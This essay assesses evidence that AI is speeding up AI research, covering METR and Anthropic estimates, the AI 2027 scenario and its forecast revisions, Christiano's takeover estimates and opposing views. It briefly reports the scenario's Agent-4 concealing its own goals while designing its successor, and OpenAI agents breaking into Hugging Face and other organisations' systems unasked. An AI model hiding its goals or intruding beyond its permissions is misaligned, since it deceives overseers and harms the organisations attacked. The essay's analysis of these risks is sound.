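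AI companies can measure how much code they produce without relying on anyone's opinion. Anthropic reported in June that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May, and that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that this increase implies each researcher's total output had more than doubled from coding tools alone. In a standard economic model, if code contributes a third of the value of research and other work can partly substitute for it, eight times as much code multiplies output by the cube root of eight, or two. But Kwa assumed that each line was as good and as concise as earlier human-written code. AI may produce longer code for the same job, and others at METR disagreed with his conclusion.

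An outside estimate, in the 2026 forum post *My picture of the present in AI*, was lower. It put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.4 times at the start of the year and 1.6 times by the spring. Engineering is only part of research, so research as a whole would have sped up by less. These estimates range from under 2 times to 12 times, but all of them imply some speed-up, and METR's data on the models themselves also suggest an acceleration. AI probably does speed up research at Anthropic, but nobody outside the company can say precisely by how much.

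### Is the speed-up still growing?

A single change in pace isn't enough to show a feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for acceleration across the industry using four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons, a combined mathematics score, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the results available up to a certain date. They used each curve to predict the next six months of results, then moved the date forward and repeated the test.

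Three of the four measures had clearly accelerated. Two separate straight lines gave the best predictions overall, one for ordinary language models and one for "reasoning models", which companies train to work through a problem in steps before answering. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep getting steeper did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not tell whether progress had sped up once or was still accelerating.

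WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies had not been training for. The other three measures mainly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so companies can train models by rewarding correct ones. Progress may not have sped up on work that is harder to check.

Reasoning models appeared in 2024, when AI was doing little of the research that produced them. Progress on benchmarks can therefore accelerate because people find a better method, without any feedback loop. METR's earlier comparison period begins in March 2024, so it may mix slow progress before reasoning models with faster progress after them. The pace just before October 2025 could then have been higher than the period's average, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

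METR's time horizons have the same difficulty. *METR Time Horizons*, another forum post, calculated from METR's revised figures that the horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027. It argued that companies had increased spending on reinforcement learning very quickly because they started from so little, and that once reinforcement learning took up a large share of their computing power, it could grow no faster than their total computing power.

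That prediction is hard to test, because METR's measurements have become unreliable just when a growing speed-up ought to become visible. METR times people on each task, then estimates the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50 or 80 percent, which it calls the model's time horizon. This requires enough long tasks that the model fails. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that even in December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes with an upper limit of over 20 hours, which METR thought probably reflected a shortage of data. Its 80 percent horizon was only 27 minutes. By May 2026 METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours, and it warned that measurements above that length were unreliable.

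Anthropic also has an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put this share at 26 percent in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figures need an independent check. The index also doesn't measure how much faster research is going. If the 26 percent took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. But Claude also helps with work that people lead, so the index could also understate its effect.

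The estimates of acceleration have risen too. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's September document for Claude Opus 5.5 gave at least 1.5, before the 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 and METR's 1.9. The rise is consistent with a growing speed-up, but all three numbers fall within METR's confidence interval, and the later ones include extra models. METR mentions signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months. The speed-up has probably grown during 2026, but the public evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that a speed-up exists.

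### Sixteen minutes of real work

Naam thinks benchmarks are badly misleading. In September OpenAI published monthly data, from January to July, on how often its AI completed real research tasks of different lengths inside the company. In November it added a longer series with a revised method. Google published a similar chart for a single period. Naam used these data to calculate the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time. He got about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, after he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

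Time horizons forecast from benchmarks are far longer than the real ones. Naam uses a rule of thumb that a model's 80 percent time horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This gives horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's real one and 41 times as long as Google's. He thinks this is because benchmark designers choose tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real research is messy.

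The gap is less damaging than it looks. METR times people who are generally skilled but new to the task, and an expert who knows the project might need as little as a tenth of the time. This alone could shrink a 33-fold gap to about threefold. If time horizons double every four months, even the whole gap amounts to about 20 months of progress.

Naam's better argument is that the real 80 percent horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends or the *AI 2027* scenario implied. If it keeps growing more slowly, it will fall further behind benchmarks instead of catching up after a fixed delay. But five months is a short period, and researchers may give models harder work as the models improve, which would hold down the success rate at any given task length. Naam's adjustment for bad requests is also uncertain, though he reports that it doesn't change his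 overall conclusions.

METR had already accepted part of this criticism. It limited its conclusion about Anthropic to well-specified tasks, and listed AECI's focus on checkable work among reasons it might have overestimated the acceleration. But METR also saw evidence that growth in AECI had sometimes understated growth in real-world impact, according to its list of limitations, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German.

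Naam's figures and METR's can both be right, because they measure different things. Naam measures how long AI can work reliably on its own, while Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them. An assistant who can be trusted with only 16 minutes of work at a time can still save a researcher hours every day if she checks the results quickly. OpenAI's data are consistent with this. Help Net Security reported in September that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in. Naam is right that a benchmark horizon of 30 hours doesn't mean 30 hours of unsupervised research, but his data are a much weaker objection to the claim that AI has made research faster.

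### Does the loop sustain itself?

Short horizons on real tasks matter more for a self-sustaining loop, because if people must check the work every few minutes, their attention limits the pace however fast the machines are. METR found that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon.

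METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers this part of the assessment's significance. This finding should reduce confidence that a shortage of chips will soon end the acceleration. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and said it was not confident in its conclusion. The absence of a bottleneck also doesn't show that the feedback is strong enough to sustain the acceleration. Anthropic kept adding computing power throughout the period, so its record can't show whether progress would have continued to accelerate without the increase.

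In July, Cunningham and colleagues had judged that AI was not yet sustaining its own acceleration. Their threshold was a productivity gain of about 15 percent per point on the capability index, and the gains that Anthropic's staff reported fell short of it. If the index has risen by 20 points since AI began to help, a twelvefold gain works out to about 13 percent per point, which is close to the threshold, while a twofold gain works out to under 4 percent. Whether the July judgment still holds therefore depends mostly on whether the Slack polls are roughly right, and METR had good reason to distrust them.

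The threshold would change with the rate of algorithmic progress. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of that rate, but the company redacted them along with other figures.

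## Published scenarios and public warnings

*AI 2027* is the best-known scenario of an intelligence explosion. Its writers announced on 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, that they expected such an explosion in 2027 after all. The same month Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board, told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of AI taking over within three years. Such warnings are good evidence that some well-informed people are worried, and why, but they don't show how common the worry is, because people choose whether to write scenarios or sign statements and nobody counts those who decline.

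### From automated coding to superintelligence

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published *AI 2027* in April 2025. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. The heads of AI companies were predicting general AI within three years, and most people found this absurd because chatbots could do so little. Alexander explained in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *2027 Intelligence Explosion* that the team wanted to fill in the months between those chatbots and general AI. He added that people who write such forecasts typically end up "totally humiliated".

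The scenario follows an invented company, OpenBrain, which builds AI mainly to speed up its own research. By early 2026, its AI assistants speed up its algorithmic progress by 50 percent. In March 2027, a model called Agent-3 codes better than the company's best programmers, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. Progress is only about four times as fast as without AI, because coding is one part of research and the copies have to share the chips used to test their ideas. By September, the company has Agent-4, which is better than any person at AI research as a whole. With 300,000 copies thinking at 50 times human speed, OpenBrain makes about a year of algorithmic progress every week and reaches superintelligence within months.

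Most of the argument depends on the step from four times to fifty times. Faster coding is soon limited by the shortage of chips, so the machines also need what AI researchers call "research taste", good judgement about which experiments are worth running. The scenario assumes that taste improves quickly and can make up for scarce chips, which economists have not been able to confirm.

Agent-4 also has goals of its own, which it hides while it helps to design its successor. The story then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain races on, and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, OpenBrain slows down, and a small group of people keeps control.

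On AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that 2027 was close to the team's modal year, the single most likely one. Many readers took it for the team's median date. A forecaster who gave 2027 a 15 percent chance, and every other year less, would consider it the most likely year but still think that the explosion would probably come at some other time.

Lifland also explained why a scenario can't simply describe the most likely event at each point. If something dramatic has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, a writer who always chose the more likely outcome would never include it, although the chance of at least one such event over two years is 52 percent. A good scenario therefore contains surprises, even though any particular set of them is very unlikely.

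Alexander's own estimates are much more cautious than the title. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he puts the chance of AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs at 25 percent by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. He calls the speed of recursive self-improvement one of the biggest gaps in his thinking. He says self-improvement might stall for lack of computing power, or progress might "go vertical".

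### How the scenario scored

The AI 2027 scenario contains many predictions that anyone can check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared actual and predicted progress on each measure. They found that overall progress was about 65 percent as fast as the scenario predicted, and later raised this estimate to about 75 percent.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
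|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| OpenAI reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| AI's speed-up of AI research | rising through 2025 | well behind |

At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the events it sets in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

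The most important result was well below the 65 percent average. An intelligence explosion depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, and the writers themselves estimated that this speedup was only 17 percent of what they had predicted. A critic quoted on the newsletter Second Thoughts pointed this out and objected that the 65 percent mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. One of the scenario's writers replied that the revenue of leading AI companies had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue is relevant because customers pay for useful work, but it doesn't measure the research speedup either. Lifland and Kokotajlo attribute the shortfall to having overestimated how much AI was already helping when they wrote the scenario.

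### Later, then earlier

The writers first pushed their dates back. By the end of 2025 they had rebuilt their forecasting model, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes a shift of roughly three to five years to those improvements. The table shows the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland gave even odds of an "automated coder", an AI system so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

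| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attribute the April change mainly to METR's time horizons growing faster than they expected. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, that reduction alone brings the date forward by about six months.

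By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had found a way to forecast without time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* starts from how much AI speeds up programmers and defines the gain as the speed-up minus 1. Kokotajlo assumed that this gain doubles every five months and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up, or a gain of 19. If AI makes coding twice as fast today, reaching that gain takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. If AI makes coding only 1.2 times as fast today, the same calculation gives the spring of 2029.

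They also published ranges, which are more informative than the medians. Lifland gave a 10 percent chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and a 90 percent chance by October 2070. All the August forecasts assume that companies go as fast as they technically can.

The forecast date moved back by several years and then forward again within about a year, so it can't be precise. Forecasters should change their minds when new evidence arrives, and these writers publish their reasons and mistakes more openly than most, but much of the movement came from changes to the model rather than from events.

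### The November update

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. A company with a SAR would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human team without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Before this update, Lifland's median for a SAR had been about 2030, and Kokotajlo, the most confident of them, had given even odds of one before 2029.

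METR's report influenced the forecasters most. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. From this, the forecasters calculated that AI had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. (The 1.7 is roughly 1 plus 80% of the extra 0.9. Dividing the current pace by the pace without AI's added help gives 1.6 instead.) They judged this to be five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In February, this measure had been the furthest behind the scenario.

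They then estimated the date of a SAR in several ways.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's reports of how much AI helps them | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the rising benefit from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of an explosion | some time in 2027 |
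| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems. Several use METR's report, and others use figures from Anthropic, including the kind of staff reports that METR itself distrusted. Davidson's model gives 2027 only if we assume that software improvements alone can set off an intelligence explosion, which is the point in dispute. The February date also becomes later if AI had sped up progress by only 1.2 times in May.

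Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November. When a measurement is that surprising, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. Suppose a forecaster starts at 4 percent and reads a report that would be five times as likely if the speed-up were real. Her estimate should rise to about 17 percent, or to 68 percent if the report would be fifty times as likely. Outsiders can't easily tell which ratio is closer to the truth because of Anthropic's redactions.

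The writers also had good reason to doubt their model, since it had little data on automated research, but they could not settle on an explanation for its failure. They warned that they had published quickly and might have made errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. They called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they thought that companies were not on track to make a SAR safe and that China could probably steal the method of training one.

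Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares much of their alarm, put the chance of a SAR in 2027 at a little under 50 percent. He worried that people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He also thought METR had found roughly what Anthropic's staff and charts had been indicating for months, so anyone who changed their forecast greatly in November had probably been too slow to change it before.

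### Christiano's forecasts

Paul Christiano's warning drew attention partly because of his record. He helped invent the method of training chatbots from human feedback and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. He had also long argued that a gradual takeoff was more likely than a sudden one. He gave the lectures as an individual, not for OpenAI.

Paul Christiano defines a takeover as AI systems deciding what happens on Earth, with people as unable to stop them as an ordinary person would be to stop the US military (Christiano and Wiblin, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz quotes further figures that Christiano gave on a podcast (*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, 2026). The September figure comes from *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque*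 (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026).

| Event | Christiano's estimate | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic loss of control within three years | 15% (September) | none stated |
| AI takeover | about 50% | companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can |
| Superintelligence within one year | perhaps one in three | no slowdown |
| Loss of control within one year | nearer 10% than 1% | some precautions |

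The 50 percent in the table applies only to the most reckless path, so the table does not show a jump from 15 to 50 percent in two months. Christiano said he hoped the real chance was much lower, though still exceptionally high. He also said he had no quantitative model or set of similar past events to work from, and that any such number was someone's subjective opinion.

He said he had recently changed his mind because of METR's report and AI's performance in mathematics and computer science. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argued that AI had produced more mathematical advances in October than people had in the previous decade, and asked what would follow if the same happened in machine learning. He conceded that machine learning is messier and needs more computing power. This weakens the comparison, because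 a mathematician can check a proof without waiting for chips to run an experiment.

Geoffrey Hinton, who organised the lectures, called the prospect "terrifying" and said he would pass the warning on to government leaders. He was repeating Christiano's forecast, and both Christiano and the AI Futures Project had relied partly on METR's report, so the three warnings are not independent. If METR has overestimated the acceleration, all three become weaker.

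### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the best-known opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published in the same month as *AI 2027*. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because it takes time for researchers to invent methods, for companies to turn them into products, for people to start using the products, and for organisations to rearrange their work around them.

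Factories took about forty years to benefit much from electricity. Replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor helped little, and the large gains came only after owners redesigned their buildings around many small motors, which required new layouts, training and habits. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the benefits of AI to be similarly slow to arrive, and adoption to be slowest in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can kill.

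They also doubt that extra intelligence always brings extra power. For instance, chance limits how well anyone can forecast an election, so they predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting such events. That prediction looks weaker than it did in 2025, since an AI model has matched superforecasters on ordinary questions, though it has not clearly beaten them.

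Slow adoption is a strong argument against a sudden change in the economy, and Alexander partly accepts it. He gives only even odds that AI would do half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90 percent of them. Slow adoption is a weaker argument against an intelligence explosion because, as Chan and colleagues point out, an AI company can use its own better model for research almost immediately. An AI system that escapes control can also act without anyone adopting it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to.

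In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with several of the writers of *AI 2027*. They agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon, that it might well not arrive this decade, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. The two sides therefore disagree much more about what will probably happen than about what governments should watch for. Narayanan and Kapoor also still study where AI fails. Chan and colleagues cite *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which both co-wrote, among their evidence that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat or can't finish a task.

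### The paper of 28 September

Chan and colleagues' paper has the most prominent signatories. Besides Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, they include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark. All of them wrote in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*. Another signatory, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, convened the 2009 Asilomar panel that reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion.

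The signatories are most confident about automation. They write that AI is on track to do most AI research and development within a few years, and that full automation in that time "should be taken seriously". They are much less sure that this would set off an intelligence explosion, and they give no probability for one. They call the evidence preliminary, sometimes mixed and in some cases indirect. They accept that AI's effect on productivity had not reached the necessary threshold, though they think newer systems are probably approaching it.

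Forecasters have estimated how large the automated workforce might be. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, a day. An AI system uses about 500,000 tokens to do work that takes a researcher a day, so the computers could do the work of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that expert AI researchers would need no more computing power than today's systems. Using all the computers this way would also leave no capacity for the company's customers.

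The claim that a year of progress might one day take five weeks comes from another calculation. It uses the growth equation for automated research, with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, the averages from three areas of AI research. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, progress is more than ten times as fast after nine doublings, which take about 17 months in total.

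The calculation's weak point is that it sets λ at 1.40, when λ is usually below 1. At 1.40, twice as many researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Halving both exponents leaves the returns to research effort, r, unchanged at about 1.4, but the tenfold speed-up then takes about 32 months instead of 17, which would still be extraordinary. The uncertainty range for r, however, extends below the threshold of 1 in two of the three areas. The calculation also leaves out shortages of computing power and data. Chan and colleagues acknowledge all of these limits except the unusually high value of λ.

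They want governments to make companies report how much research AI is doing, to consider placing independent auditors inside those companies, and to rehearse an intelligence explosion in war games. They do not ask for an immediate halt, but they want governments to prepare ways to pause particular research or limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period. They warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except a favoured one.

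Coverage of the paper dropped much of this caution. The paper says only that AI able to automate its own improvement could create an intelligence explosion. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reported that such AI "will create" one, although the same article later called an explosion "far from certain".

### Calls to slow down, and who gains

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress between companies, and seeking cooperation between countries. He committed Anthropic to the first of these unilaterally. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* that Amodei sets out what he thinks legislation should contain in a second essay.

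Earlier in the year, Amodei had put the chance of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90 percent, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026). Amodei said little about catastrophe in that interview. He had long expected very capable machines, so what changed in September was mainly how urgently he thought companies should slow down.

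Donald Trump and Jensen Huang have both disagreed publicly, but neither was forecasting how fast machines would improve. Trump vowed in September never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. Huang, then head of the chip company Nvidia, had said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. His argument with Amodei was largely about jobs and who should be allowed to build AI. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion might also oppose slowing down, for fear that China would get there first.

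Both sides have money at stake. A slowdown would cost Nvidia sales. A warning that AI may soon be overwhelmingly powerful can also advertise it. The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the dangers of AI, but its *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* acknowledges that companies have an incentive to create hype. Anthropic could benefit from rules that slow its competitors or that small companies can't afford to follow. Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also warned investors that AI could pose an "existential threat to humanity". The warning appears in its share prospectus, a document in which companies list many possible disasters partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

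Commercial motives can't explain all of the concern. Kokotajlo risked millions of dollars in shares when he left OpenAI and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. OpenAI gave up valuable time when it paused the training of its most advanced models. However, it did so after its agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and it has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. Actions like these are better evidence of sincere worry than a signature because they involve a sacrifice, but they don't make the forecast more accurate.

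### What a signature leaves out

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and company heads, including Hinton, Bengio, Amodei and Sam Altman, signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no date or probability and did not mention machines improving machines, so someone could have signed it whether they expected an intelligence explosion within five years or thought one impossible.

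Chan and colleagues are far more specific, but they still mainly ask governments to take a possibility seriously. Ines Moreau, who puts the chance of an intelligence explosion by 2056 at 9 percent, could honestly sign their paper, and so could someone who puts it at 90 percent by 2030. More signatures would therefore not show which view is more common.

Forecasters who give probabilities at least make a specific claim, and two of the AI Futures Project's forecasts come due at the end of 2027. Even these may be hard to score, because a company is unlikely to dismiss all of its researchers to show that it has a SAR. The forecast also applies only if nobody deliberately slows down, so it can't be proved right or wrong if governments or companies act on the warning.
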